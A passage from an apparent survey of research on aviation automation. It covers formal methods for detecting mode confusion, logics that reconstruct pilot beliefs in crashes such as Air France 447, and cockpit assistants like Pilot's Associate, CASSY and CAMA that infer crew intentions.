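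Experts can also supply a mental model. Javaux asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots about 268 possible mode changes on the A340. They rated how important it was for pilots to know each condition that governs a change, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Removing every condition with an average below 2.5 leaves a minimal model that should still be safe. For example, the limits on pitch and bank for switching on both autopilots together scored 1.5 and were removed. The experts agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. They relied on recalling incidents and difficult cases, so they could easily have missed a rare one. Crow and colleagues therefore propose running the minimal model through the same exhaustive search.

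If real pilots hold different models, they may make opposite mistakes with the same autopilot. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, shows this for a design that he identifies elsewhere as the Boeing 737's. A pilot is climbing to 27,000 feet, and the autopilot begins its capture at 25,000. At 26,000 the pilot selects a new altitude, and the aircraft responds as follows:

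- If the new altitude is 26,500 feet, it climbs and levels off there.
- If the new altitude is 25,500 feet, it descends and levels off there.
- If the new altitude is 24,500 feet, it climbs without limit.

The autopilot compares the new altitude with the one at which the capture began. A pilot who has learned from everyday experience expects the aircraft to go to whatever altitude is selected, which is wrong if the pilot selects 24,500 feet. A pilot who relies on the training manual expects the aircraft to climb without limit whenever the new altitude is below it, and so mispredicts what happens at a setting of 25,500 feet. In 1989 a crew selected 24,000 feet during such a capture. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute, and neither pilot noticed until it was at 28,500 feet and a controller asked for their altitude.

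A designer who is unsure which model pilots hold can test the autopilot against both. Here, a compromise between the two models would also fail, because the cockpit does not display the altitude at which the capture began, and pilots cannot reliably predict what the aircraft will do without it. Rushby considers the design flawed and suggests a light that shows when the aircraft is going to level off. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a set of design guidelines, similarly recommends that displays show the current mode and the conditions under which it will change.

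Rushby argues that most reported automation surprises come from designs that no plausible mental model could match. If so, a model of a generic pilot is enough to expose them. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, provide some evidence on how much pilots differ. They asked 89 airline pilots to explain an event much like the one in 1989. About 49 per cent gave only acceptable explanations, 42 per cent gave no acceptable ones, and the rest gave a mixture. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training accounted for the difference. Explaining an event on paper differs from predicting one in flight, and some pilots were asked about an aircraft they did not fly. A faulty design could also be expected to produce this split. Still, the results suggest that an autopilot could match one generic model and surprise a large share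 of its pilots.

### Hidden transitions in a Petri net

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais object that Rushby's method requires assumptions about what pilots think. They instead track what the pilot has done and seen, using a Petri net, a diagram of places and transitions. A place stands for a state, and a token in it means the state currently holds. A transition stands for an event that changes the state. It can fire only when every place leading into it contains a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition leads to.

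Pizziol and colleagues give the autopilot one token and the pilot's awareness another. Suppose both tokens are in places marked "level flight". If the pilot selects a climb, the transition moves both to "climb", because pilots know about their own actions. If the autopilot starts a climb by itself and the pilot does not find out, only the autopilot's token moves, and the pilot's belief is out of date. The researchers call this transition hidden if the autopilot gives no feedback, and unseen if the pilot misses the feedback.

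The program detects a conflict by finding a transition that can no longer fire. For example, the transition for a climb selected by the pilot needs a token in both "level flight" places, one for the autopilot's state and one for the pilot's belief. If the autopilot is climbing while the pilot believes the aircraft is level, the autopilot's place is empty, so the transition is dead and the program reports a conflict. Software could recognise the contradiction directly only if somebody had listed every such pair in advance, which is hardly practical. The same test detects an autopilot that silently reverses a pilot's action, and an action that changes a second setting without the pilot's knowledge.

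Pizziol and colleagues also drew a net of the MD-88 case. In this net, reaching the selected altitude leads to altitude hold only if there is a token in "armed" or "capturing". The autopilot emptied "armed" when it began to level off, and the captain then emptied "capturing" by turning the wheel, so altitude hold did not engage when the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. The net shows this flaw without a mental model of the pilot.

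In the nets that include a token for the pilot, the pilot can go wrong only by missing a change. A 737 pilot who saw every mode change but trusted the training manual's mistaken model would cause no conflict in such a net. Rushby's method can find that error, but only if somebody first thinks of that model and writes it down.

### Ten pilots and three conflicts

The researchers designed an autopilot based on several real ones and searched its net for transitions that could go dead. In this way they found the three mode changes that they tested on ten light-aircraft pilots. The pilots had between 55 and 12,000 flying hours, and an average of 314 hours in automated cockpits. Before the 15-minute test flight, the researchers told the pilots that they would face abnormal situations, taught them the autopilot's logic until they had recited it correctly at least twice, and gave them an hour of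 simulator training.

| Conflict | Pilots who met it | Pilots who noticed | Pilots who resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot climbs instead of levelling off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Autopilot disconnects during a climb | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Autopilot levels off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The unwanted climb took the aircraft towards traffic 600 feet above, and the main clue was a vertical speed shown in red. One of the ten pilots slowed down in time and never encountered the conflict. Eight failed to resolve it, and all eight said afterwards that they had noticed nothing, although one had reacted during the flight. They had been busy entering the controller's instructions into the autopilot.

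The autopilot disconnected just below 11,000 feet, when a jet stream briefly took the aircraft over its maximum speed. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm, and the aircraft kept climbing. Every pilot noticed, because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their target altitude. Half of them took 18 seconds or longer to respond, although they only had to press the autopilot button.

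In the last conflict, the pilots were descending to 5,000 feet when the controller told them to speed up. Near the speed limit, the autopilot's protection called for a climb, but the selected altitude was below the aircraft. The autopilot levelled off, as it was programmed to do when it received inconsistent targets like these. Only one pilot said afterwards that he had understood its behaviour. The others thought it had failed.

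These failures are striking because the participants had just practised all three recoveries. But the group was small, and everyone faced the conflicts in the same order. The researchers also did not test automatic changes that the net had not flagged, so the experiment cannot show how well the net separates dangerous changes from safe ones. They acknowledge that it may miss some conflicts. A designer also could not have used the net to predict that pilots would recover from the disconnection far more often than from the other two conflicts, because it flagged all three alike.

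In the last conflict, eight of these pilots noticed that something was wrong but hardly any knew why, which also counts against the assumption that pilots merely miss changes. Pizziol and colleagues suggest that this conflict was harder to understand because two hidden transitions combined. They recommend a message that gives the reason, for example that the aircraft has levelled off because its speed is excessive and the selected vertical speed is inconsistent. Redesign is not always possible, since an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves the autopilot's operating envelope.

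### What a design-time model cannot know

In the descent towards high ground, the pilot may know about the ridge but expect the autopilot to level off above it. An autopilot that handled descents as the MD-88's handled climbs could create this false expectation. The pilot would select a safe altitude, the autopilot would begin to level off, and the pilot would then adjust the rate of descent, which would cancel the altitude capture. A search during design would find this sequence, and the designer could remove it for every future crew, which no warning in flight can do. The search would show that a pilot could come to hold the false belief, but not whether the pilot now approaching the ridge holds it. Logics of belief address that question, because they can reconstruct a crew's beliefs from their actions.

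The pilots in these models also either expect the aircraft to level off or do not, whereas a real pilot may be only fairly sure and so check the display. Without degrees of belief, the models cannot represent how likely a pilot is to miss a given change, which varied greatly in the simulator flights. Rushby adds that his method does not cover overloaded attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model.

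Some recent work models individual operators instead of a generic one. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) fits 12 parameters separately to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. It models how each person's trust, perceived risk and workload rise and fall, and predicts when that person will rely on the automation. The model fits several participants well, but it does not include beliefs about modes, so it could not reveal a surprise like the MD-88's.

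*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) extends the search by modelling a pilot and a machine-learning system as a team. The model checker found a case in which the system keeps using an unreliable sensor even though a reliable one is available, and the pilot neither agrees nor objects. A designer who assumed that pilots always respond would have missed this case. A machine that has its own model of the operator is even harder to verify, because that model may be wrong.

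In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) generate the model of the human automatically. They start with a simulated driver based on a psychological theory of how people perceive, decide and act. A learning program presents this driver with sequences of gaps to the car ahead and condenses the responses into a state machine with 13 states. Another program then searches for a strategy that keeps the cars apart whatever the 13-state driver does. The resulting automation accepts the driver's choice when the gap is safe, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high.

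The guarantee holds only for drivers who behave like the 13-state machine, and no real drivers took part. Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to refine the machine whenever the strategy fails with the full simulated driver, but they have not yet done so. Their machine describes how a driver controls the car but not what the driver believes about the automation. Existing methods for finding such strategies assume that the automation can observe the driver's entire cognitive state, which they call unrealistic. In practice, the automation would have to infer that state from the driver's behaviour and from weak physiological signals.

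## Reconstructing what a pilot believed from what the pilot did

Some logicians and computer scientists use formal logic to work out what a crew believed before an accident. They write down what the pilot could see, what the pilot did and what a trained pilot would conclude, and then look for beliefs that make the actions reasonable.

Several papers have used the crash of Air France flight 447 as a test case. On 1 June 2009 the aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its Pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched from normal law to an alternate law without stall protection. The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

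A pilot recovers from a stall by pushing the stick forward. The stall alarm sounded more than 75 times, yet the pilot mostly pulled back. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, suggested in its 2012 report that he may have mistaken the stall for an overspeed, for which pulling back is the right response. A stalling aircraft shakes, and he may have associated the shaking with high speed. He may instead have thought that stall protection was still working and would let him pull back safely as hard as he liked. Either belief would explain why he pulled, but a pilot who holds the first needs to know about the aircraft's speed, while one who holds the second needs to know which control law the aircraft is in.

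### Knowledge and belief in symbols

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge, and doxastic logic is the logic of belief. K p means "the pilot knows that p", and B p means "the pilot believes that p". The sign ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies".

Logicians define both operators using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The pilot knows p if p is true in every world that the pilot's information leaves open, and believes p if p is true in every world the pilot considers plausible. The pilot's information never rules out the actual world, so anything the pilot knows is true. The pilot can still believe something false, because the pilot may consider the actual world implausible.

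The usual axioms include these:

- K p ⇒ p. Whatever the pilot knows is true.
- K p ⇒ K K p. A pilot who knows something knows that they know it (positive introspection).
- ¬K p ⇒ K ¬K p. A pilot who does not know something knows that they don't (negative introspection).
- B p ⇒ ¬B ¬p. The pilot never believes both a statement and its opposite.

Negative introspection is too strong an assumption about people, because it requires a pilot who does not know which law the aircraft is in to always be aware of not knowing it. Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe therefore left this axiom out of Agent Safety Logic, which combines knowledge, belief and the safety of actions. A successor, Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL), also represents how actions change the world and what people know about it. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018), Ahrenbach also drops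 positive introspection from DASL, because he considers the usual assumptions about knowledge too strong for real people.

Both logics still assume, unrealistically, that people know every logical consequence of what they know. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) avoids this assumption by giving the operator a small set of inferences and limiting how many the operator can make at once. For example, a driver who sees 40 mph on the speedometer just after passing a 25 mph sign can infer that they might get a speeding ticket. The operator may be unable to reach a conclusion that takes many such steps, particularly in an emergency. Moses and Shamo then ask whether the operator's knowledge is adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is misbehaving. They assume that the displays are good enough for the task, which was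 not true of Flight 447's airspeed indicators.

### What an unsafe action implies

Both of Ahrenbach's logics assume that a pilot performs an action only if he believes it is safe. "Safe" has to mean safe all things considered, since a pilot may accept one danger to escape a worse one.

DASL gives each action a condition under which it is possible and a stricter condition under which it is safe. For a hard nose-up command at cruising altitude, Ahrenbach's safety condition is that the aircraft is in normal law and all three airspeed readings show cruising speed. If *s* stands for this condition, *s* was false on Flight 447 when the pilot pulled. The logic then gives the following argument:

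1. The pilot commanded a hard climb, so he believed that *s* was true (B s).
2. But *s* was false, so he did not know it (¬K s).
3. In this logic, anyone who believes something also believes that they know it. He therefore believed that he knew *s* (B K s).
4. If he had known that he did not know *s*, he would also have believed that he did not know it, which contradicts step 3. He was therefore unaware of his own ignorance (¬K ¬K s).

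Ahrenbach checked the argument with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. He also proved a general version, in which any action taken while its safety condition is false leads to the same conclusion. He applies it to two crashes. On Copa Airlines flight 201, which crashed in Panama in 1992, the captain believed the aircraft was banking left because of a faulty attitude indicator. He rolled it 80 degrees to the right, into a dive that killed everyone on board. Asiana flight 214 hit an embankment short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013. Ahrenbach uses the logic to infer that its captain believed the autothrottle was on when it was off.

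Conversely, a pilot who knows that *s* is false will not perform the action. A computer that detects an unsafe action could therefore look up the action's safety condition, find the part that is false, and tell the pilot.

This reasoning assumes that the pilot chose the action because he thought it was safe. At Nagoya, the first officer engaged go-around mode by mistake. Under the logic, his action would imply that he believed a go-around was safe, even though he had not meant to start one. A panicking pilot may also act without forming any belief about safety.

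Even when an action is deliberate, the inference can attribute too many beliefs to the pilot. In Ahrenbach's account of Flight 447, two of the three airspeed readings were far too low. Because the safety condition covers the readings as well as the flight law, the logic implies that the pilot believed all three showed cruising speed. He may have been wrong about the flight law, but it is hard to believe that he was also wrong about what the displays showed.

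### The case for a simpler diagnosis

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by Honeywell and SRI International, reproduced Agent Safety Logic in another proof-checking program. The proofs were valid, but the researchers found them unconvincing.

One of their objections concerns Air India flight 855. The captain's attitude indicator wrongly showed a bank to the right, and he crashed the aircraft by banking steeply to the left. Ahrenbach and Goodloe's analysis uses the condition "all artificial horizons indicate a steep right bank", which was false because only the captain's did. But nothing in the logic connects this condition with the left turn. An analyst could replace it with "today is Christmas Day", and as long as the crash happened on another date, the same proof would lead to the conclusion that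 the captain crashed because he was unaware that he did not know the date. DASL is less open to this objection because it attaches a safety condition to each action, but an analyst still has to choose the right condition.

Alves and colleagues also object to the diagnosis. Ahrenbach and Goodloe drop negative introspection from their logic and then blame the accidents on its absence, which looks contrived. They could not restore it, because step 3 of their argument relies on the unusual axiom that believing something means believing that one knows it. Combined with negative introspection, this axiom would turn every belief into knowledge, so no pilot could hold a false belief. But leaving negative introspection out makes every unsafe action by a rational pilot count as a failure of negative introspection, so the diagnosis cannot distinguish one accident from another.

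A simpler diagnosis is that the pilot held a false belief. This follows from the first step and the fact that *s* was false, with no need for beliefs about knowledge. The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. If pilots are unaware of their ignorance, the cockpit should alert them to it, but if they hold a false belief, the automation should correct the faulty reading behind it or challenge the action. Alves and colleagues point to two other accidents that Ahrenbach and Goodloe analysed, Birgenair flight 301 and Aeroperu flight 603. A wasps' nest had blocked a Pitot tube on the first aircraft, and maintenance tape covered the static ports, which sense air pressure, on the second. Both crews knew that their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without them, so making them more aware of what they did not know would have achieved little.

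Alves and colleagues sketch an alternative based on the state machines that Rushby, one of the report's authors, had used to find mode confusions. They model the aircraft and the pilot as separate machines, and the pilot's beliefs as variables that may not match the facts. In their simplified version of Flight 447, a model checker found a path to a stall in four steps:

1. The Pitot tubes become blocked, the autopilot disconnects and stall protection is lost.
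2. The instruments begin to conflict. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that stall protection is on.
3. The pilot pulls back on the stick.
4. The aircraft stalls.

This model is easier to read than the modal proofs, and it separates what the pilot believes from how the aircraft works. But the researchers wrote the rule that makes the pilot pull in these circumstances, so the search is evidence only that their explanation is consistent. They describe both approaches as very preliminary.

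### Finding the smallest set of mistakes

The methods so far start with one explanation and check it. In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues instead use a program to generate many explanations. They assume that the pilot's actions made sense to him, so if an action contradicts what he should have concluded, he must have ignored something. The program searches for what that could have been.

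The analyst gives the program the pilot's initial beliefs, his goals, his rules of reasoning, and his observations and actions at each moment. The analyst also enters some permanent rules, such as the rule that nobody can push and pull the stick at once. The program may discard beliefs, observations and ordinary rules, but not the permanent rules or the action the pilot took.

In logic, belief revision means restoring consistency to a set of beliefs after new information contradicts them. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that it is cold, and that rain in cold weather means snow, and then looks outside and sees no snow. They can restore consistency by dropping any one of the three beliefs or by rejecting the observation. Dropping the beliefs about both rain and cold would be excessive, since dropping either one is enough.

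A minimal correction set contains no such excess. In symbols, if Φ is the whole set of statements, M is a minimal correction set when

- Φ without M is consistent, and
- putting any single member of M back makes it inconsistent again.

In the example, "it is raining" is a minimal correction set by itself, so a set that also includes "it is cold" is not minimal. Removing any one minimal correction set leaves a candidate mental state, which consists of everything the person still accepts.

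For Flight 447, Fouillard and colleagues give the pilot seven rules:

1. Shaking means a stall.
2. The stall alarm means a stall.
3. Acceleration means an overspeed.
4. If the aircraft is not stalled, a faster descent means an overspeed.
5. Pulling the stick ends an overspeed.
6. Pushing the stick ends a stall.
7. When the flight director, a display that recommends manoeuvres, calls for a pull, the pilot should pull.

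A permanent rule states that an aircraft cannot be in a stall and an overspeed at the same time. The pilot's goals are to avoid both. The researchers then reduce the accident to four moments:

| Time | What the pilot could observe | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruments show an abrupt acceleration, the stall alarm sounds, the aircraft shakes | Pulled |
| 2 | Alarm and shaking stop, the descent gets faster, the flight director calls for a pull | Pulled |
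| 3 | Alarm still off, the descent gets faster still, the flight director calls for a pull | Pushed |
| 4 | Alarm returns, the descent gets faster still, the flight director calls for a pull | Pulled |

At time 1, the alarm and the shaking imply a stall, but the acceleration implies an overspeed. There are six minimal ways to resolve this conflict. In two, the pilot ignores either the acceleration or the rule that acceleration means an overspeed, and concludes that the aircraft has stalled. In the other four, he dismisses both the alarm and the shaking, each by ignoring either the sign itself or the rule that it means a stall, and concludes that the aircraft is going too fast.

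The pilot then pulls back, which is what he should do if he believes the aircraft is flying too fast, so the four explanations in which he believes this need no further mistake. If he believes the aircraft is stalling, he should push forward, so the program has to remove something else to explain why he pulls, such as his knowledge that pushing forward ends a stall.

The program makes two such revisions at each moment, one after the observations and one after the action. Different choices lead to different mental states, and each of these branches again at the next revision. This produces 903 complete sequences, which the researchers call scenarios.

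### Choosing among 903 explanations

Many of the 903 scenarios are absurd. In one, the pilot begins by forgetting every rule that would let him recognise either a stall or an overspeed, so his first action would be random. To find the plausible ones, Fouillard and colleagues look for patterns that resemble known cognitive biases, the mental shortcuts that lead people into predictable errors. They define four of these patterns:

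- In attention bias, a person focuses on an observation that threatens one of their goals and ignores another observation. For example, a pilot hears a fuel alarm and makes an emergency landing, although the aircraft still has a reserve.
- In commitment bias, a person repeats an action that has just failed, like a driver who keeps braking on ice.
- In overconfidence, a person makes a prediction and rejects evidence against it.
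- In confirmation bias, a person faced with conflicting information keeps whatever supports an existing belief.

The researchers describe several scenarios in detail. The table shows what the pilot ignores in three of them.

| Time | Persistent pilot | Overconfident pilot | Pilot who does not recognise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The alarm, and the rule that shaking means a stall | The alarm, and the rule that shaking means a stall | The shaking, and the rule that the alarm means a stall |
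| 2 | The rule that pulling ends an overspeed | The faster descent | The rule that pulling ends an overspeed |
| 3 | The flight director | The flight director, and the rule that pulling ends an overspeed | The flight director |
| 4 | The rule that the alarm means a stall | The rule that the alarm means a stall | Nothing |

The persistent pilot thinks he is flying too fast, and pulls again even though the first pull did not work. He then suspects the flight director and tries pushing. When the alarm returns, he decides it does not indicate a stall. The overconfident pilot is so sure the first pull has worked that he disregards the faster descent, and he realises his mistake only at time 3. Both scenarios include the three factors the BEA suggested: the pilot associated the shaking with high speed, his attention was too narrow to notice the alarm, and the flight director made the alarm seem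 irrelevant. The program adds a possible commitment bias or overconfidence, which the BEA did not propose.

In one scenario, the pilot does not recognise the alarm, having never learned to connect it with a stall. This is plausible because the BEA noted that pilots had little training in stalls and the stall alarm. By time 4 this pilot has no idea what to do. That fits the cockpit voice recording, in which the crew say they have lost control and do not understand anything. In another scenario, the pilot recognises the stall but does not know how to recover from it.

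The agreement with the BEA only weakly supports the method. Fouillard and colleagues took the accident's details from the BEA's report and sorted the scenarios by hand, using patterns that match its analysis. They had not yet shown the other scenarios to aviation experts. They also admit that related biases are hard to tell apart, and their own account describes the overconfident pilot's last mistake first as confirmation bias and then as attention bias. The patterns also give no probabilities, so they cannot show whether the persistent pilot is twice or a hundred times as likely as the overconfident one.

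The program can also only produce explanations in which the pilot discards something the analyst has written down, so it cannot give him an extra false belief. On the A330, the stall alarm cuts out when the measured airspeed is very low, even if the aircraft is still stalled. Pushing the stick could therefore bring the alarm back, and a pilot might conclude that pushing was causing the stall. None of the 903 scenarios can include this belief, because no rule connects the stick with the alarm. They also exclude Ahrenbach's explanation, that the pilot believed he was in normal law, because the model does not represent flight laws.

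Ahrenbach calls the belief in normal law the only explanation for the pilot's inputs, and does not mention that the pilot may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. Alves and colleagues suggest that the pilot might have known that the aircraft had left normal law without knowing that this removed stall protection. A display of the current law would help a pilot who had missed the change, but one who misunderstood it would need training, and one who believed the aircraft was flying too fast would need reliable speed information.

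The analysts also give different accounts of what the pilot saw. In Ahrenbach's, two airspeed readings are much too low, while in Fouillard's the instruments show an abrupt acceleration. The accounts begin at different moments, so they could both be right, but a pilot who saw an abrupt acceleration would be much more likely to infer an overspeed than one who saw low readings. What the analyst concludes about the pilot's beliefs therefore depends largely on which moments and instruments the analyst includes.

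### When the instruments disagree

In January 2016 a CRJ-200 cargo jet crashed in northern Sweden, killing both pilots. The captain's display wrongly showed the nose rising steeply, so he pushed the nose down. The co-pilot's display was correct. As on the Copa and Air India flights, the captain's action would have been reasonable if his display had been right. Using a logic like Ahrenbach's, the automation would infer from his action that he believed the nose was too high, but it could call this belief false only if it knew which display to trust.

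Selmer Bringsjord's research group has studied how an aircraft could work this out itself. The researchers used OSCAR, a program for defeasible reasoning, in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion. If one display shows the nose rising, that is a reason to believe it is, but a second display showing level flight undermines that reason, and the program has to weigh the two. Given a formal description of the Swedish case, OSCAR quickly found a partial solution to the problem the pilots had failed to solve. The group then proposed a more expressive logic to overcome OSCAR's limitations, for use in future aircraft that would reason alongside their crews.

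Alves and colleagues also recommend having the automation diagnose faulty instruments, which they think it would almost certainly do better than pilots. Aircraft carry several sensors for the same quantity, and when these disagree, the pilots often have to decide which one to believe. On Air India flight 855, software could have used other sources to correct the captain's display before he acted on it. Correcting the display prevents the false belief from forming, so nobody has to infer it from a dangerous manoeuvre. The diagnosis would have been harder on Flight 447, where ice affected more than one airspeed source.

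### Running the inference in flight

Ahrenbach proposes using DASL in an in-flight monitor that would compare each control input with the state of the aircraft. If an input's safety condition did not hold, the monitor would infer which readings the pilot was unaware of, and then dim or remove less important information until the pilot corrected the input. Researchers tried a similar remedy in the ground-robot experiment. Ahrenbach adds that when Flight 447's two pilots made conflicting inputs, the computer could have inferred that neither was aware of what the other was doing.

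He reported that a prototype was under construction, but his paper contains no test with pilots. His thesis on the earlier logic, *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, describes its proposed remedy as not fully explored. The monitor also depends on pilots coming to know the right information when they see it. On Flight 447, the stall alarm gave correct information dozens of times without the pilots coming to know it.

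Such a monitor would be most reliable when checking the pilot's beliefs about the automation's own state. The flight computers on Flight 447 had reliable data showing that they had left normal law, so they could have detected that a pilot was acting as if normal law still applied. But they had no reliable airspeed data, so a monitor checking the pilot's beliefs about speed would have been using the same faulty readings as the pilot.

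Generating explanations during the flight would be harder still. The 903 scenarios correspond to an average of 2.34 options at each of eight revisions. At that rate, ten moments, or 20 revisions, would produce about 24 million scenarios. An investigator can also use later actions to interpret earlier ones. For example, the pilot's push at time 3 suggests that he had begun to doubt his diagnosis. A monitor has to respond to the first pull before the later actions have happened.

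Someone would also have to write the rules before the emergency. Fouillard and colleagues could choose seven rules because they knew how the flight had ended. Ahrenbach suggests working through the flight manual and encoding every action and instrument reading. This would give the monitor wide coverage but leave out anything the manual's writers had not foreseen.

In the descent towards high ground, a DASL monitor could treat the continued descent as an action whose safety condition is that no terrain lies ahead. It would then infer that the pilot falsely believes the way is clear. This inference would be correct for a pilot who is unaware of the ridge, but wrong for one who knows about it and is about to level off, because the monitor does not consider the pilot's plan. If the map is wrong and there is no ridge, the monitor would treat a pilot's true belief that the way is clear as false.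 An unconscious pilot has not chosen to descend, so the descent is not evidence of what that pilot believes. A monitor that treated it as a choice would try to inform someone who cannot respond.

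## Cockpit assistants that infer what the crew intends

Since the 1980s, engineers have built experimental cockpit assistants that try to work out what the crew are planning to do. These assistants compare the crew's actions with a stored description of what crews do on a flight and infer the crew's intention from the match, a method researchers call plan recognition. Much of the early work came from the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate, the German assistants CASSY and CAMA, and the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

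### Matching actions to plans

The designers begin with a library of goals (such as delivering a load), the plans that could achieve each goal, and the actions a crew would take to carry out each plan. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes the library for the Army's helicopter, which covers essentially every task the crew can perform, with alternative ways of performing it. Each task has conditions that start and end it. Before take-off, the library is narrowed to a model of the planned mission.

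In flight, the assistant repeats five steps:

1. It records the crew's actions, such as control movements and keyboard entries, and the state of the aircraft and its surroundings.
2. It works out which tasks should be under way and which actions they require.
3. It compares these with the crew's actions. If they agree, it updates its record of progress.
4. If they disagree, it searches the library for another plan that would explain what the crew did.
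5. It decides what the mismatch means and responds.

For the search, the Army's assistant used templates, which are stored patterns of actions typical of a plan. Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam's *FRICO* describes a newer assistant for pilots flying alone, which instead uses planning software to construct the shortest plan that accounts for the actions so far. This is a sensible default, but it can mislead when a pilot has a good reason to do something in a roundabout way.

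A mismatch can have three causes. If the crew have made an error, the assistant should warn them. If they have changed their intention, it should adopt the new plan. If the assistant itself is wrong, because its data are faulty, its stored plan is out of date or its library is incomplete, it should check its information or ask the crew.

The search alone cannot determine which of these has happened, because a slip can match a plan in the library by chance and a sound plan can be missing from it. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots. One had worked on a project whose engineers wanted to stop the aircraft from entering no-fly areas, and he objected that the mission might be inside such an area.

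### Leaving the route near a storm

In a hypothetical case, an airliner is flying north on a filed route that bends left at a waypoint and then passes close to a storm. At the waypoint, the aircraft flies straight on, which takes it east of the storm. The crew may have decided to avoid the weather, or the autopilot may still be holding a heading that a controller gave them earlier because they forgot to switch it back to following the route. The aircraft's track is the same in both cases, so the assistant needs other evidence.

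| Evidence | Favours a deliberate diversion | Favours a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Crew selected the heading just before the waypoint | Heading has not changed since the controller's earlier instruction |
| Weather radar | Crew adjusted it in the last few minutes | Nobody has touched it |
| Radio | Crew asked to go around the weather | Crew agreed to rejoin the route |
| Flight computer | Crew are entering a waypoint beyond the storm | Crew are preparing for the next waypoint on the old route |

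None of these observations is conclusive. A busy crew might turn first and call the controller a minute later, for example.

If most of the evidence favours a diversion, the assistant works out a route around the storm, recalculates the fuel and arrival time, and displays: "New route east of weather. Arrival six minutes later. Accept?" If most of the evidence favours a slip, it displays: "Route turned left at the waypoint. Autopilot is holding heading. Storm near the route." The message mentions the storm because a crew who simply obeyed a reminder to turn left would fly towards it.

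The assistant could also be wrong. If a controller has cleared the crew to fly straight on and the assistant cannot process speech, its stored route is out of date and both messages are inappropriate. A better message would be "Has your clearance changed?"

If the assistant mistakes a diversion for a slip, the crew get an unnecessary warning. Mistaking a slip for a diversion can be worse, because the assistant then changes its stored route to match the error and no longer detects a deviation to warn them about. Asking the crew to accept the new route gives them another chance to notice the error. But frequent questions are tiresome. One pilot whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed complained about systems that respond to everything the pilot does with "what are you doing now?"

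### Pilot's Associate

The US Air Force started the Pilot's Associate programme in 1985 to develop what its engineers called an electronic crewmember. The assistant represented the pilot's activity as a plan-goal graph, a network that links goals to the plans that could achieve them and plans to the actions that carry them out. When an action did not fit the current plan, the software searched the graph for another goal it might serve. If it found none, it treated the action as a possible error.

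*The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995), the proceedings of a 1994 workshop, includes principles that engineers developed from this work. Under these principles, the human has ultimate control, and the assistant must follow the human's lead, never seize control, and behave predictably. The pilot must always be able to turn it off.

These principles determine who has authority as firmly as the fixed rules on aircraft in service do. The assistant's inference about the pilot affects what help it offers, but the pilot always prevails when commands conflict. This protects a pilot who is right when the machine is wrong, but it would not have saved the F-16 student who was unconscious over Arizona and needed Auto GCAS to take the controls.

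Taylor and Reising record design lessons from the programme but give no figure for how often the assistant recognised a pilot's intention. Among the other participants, the developers of Copilote Electronique, a French assistant, listed recognising intentions as one of their hardest technical problems, and the workshop's software designers questioned whether a complete assistant could run in real time.

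### CASSY and CAMA

Reiner Onken's group at the German armed forces' university in Munich developed the Cockpit Assistant System, CASSY. It generated a flight plan, modelled how a pilot should fly it, and compared that model with what the crew did. A separate module classified deviations as errors or signs of a new intention. CASSY could warn or prompt the crew, who could give it complex instructions by voice.

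The researchers installed CASSY in a test aircraft and flew it for 11 hours, partly in dense traffic around major German airports. Two pilots took part, with airline pilots as additional observers. According to Taylor and Reising, the participants generally thought the warnings and prompts were justified, and these often led to a correction. These results are encouraging, but few serious errors are likely in 11 hours, and the participants' judgments of the warnings do not show how many errors CASSY missed.

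Its military successor, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), was designed for transport crews who fly partly through ordinary air traffic and partly at low level over hostile territory. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes two models of the pilot. A normative model contains the behaviour that handbooks and air traffic rules prescribe, and an adaptive model covers the individual pilot's habits.

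When the pilot's behaviour differs from what these models predict, CAMA compares it with the mission's objectives and the goals of the flight plan to classify it as erroneous or intentional. CAMA warns the pilot of an error and proposes a correction. If the behaviour is intentional, CAMA changes its own plan to match, so the pilot does not have to explain the behaviour. CAMA can move the controls only at the pilot's request.

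Lenz and Onken assume that the crew have the same goals as those stored in CAMA. Without some such assumption, CAMA could not distinguish an error from an intention. But a crew may give up one goal for another, such as accepting a late arrival to avoid a storm. The classification also has no category for machine errors. Lenz and Onken recognise that a crew may reject a proposal because of something the designers left out. CAMA then treats the crew's response as new information and plans again, so it can accommodate a crew who are right without identifying what was wrong with its own data.

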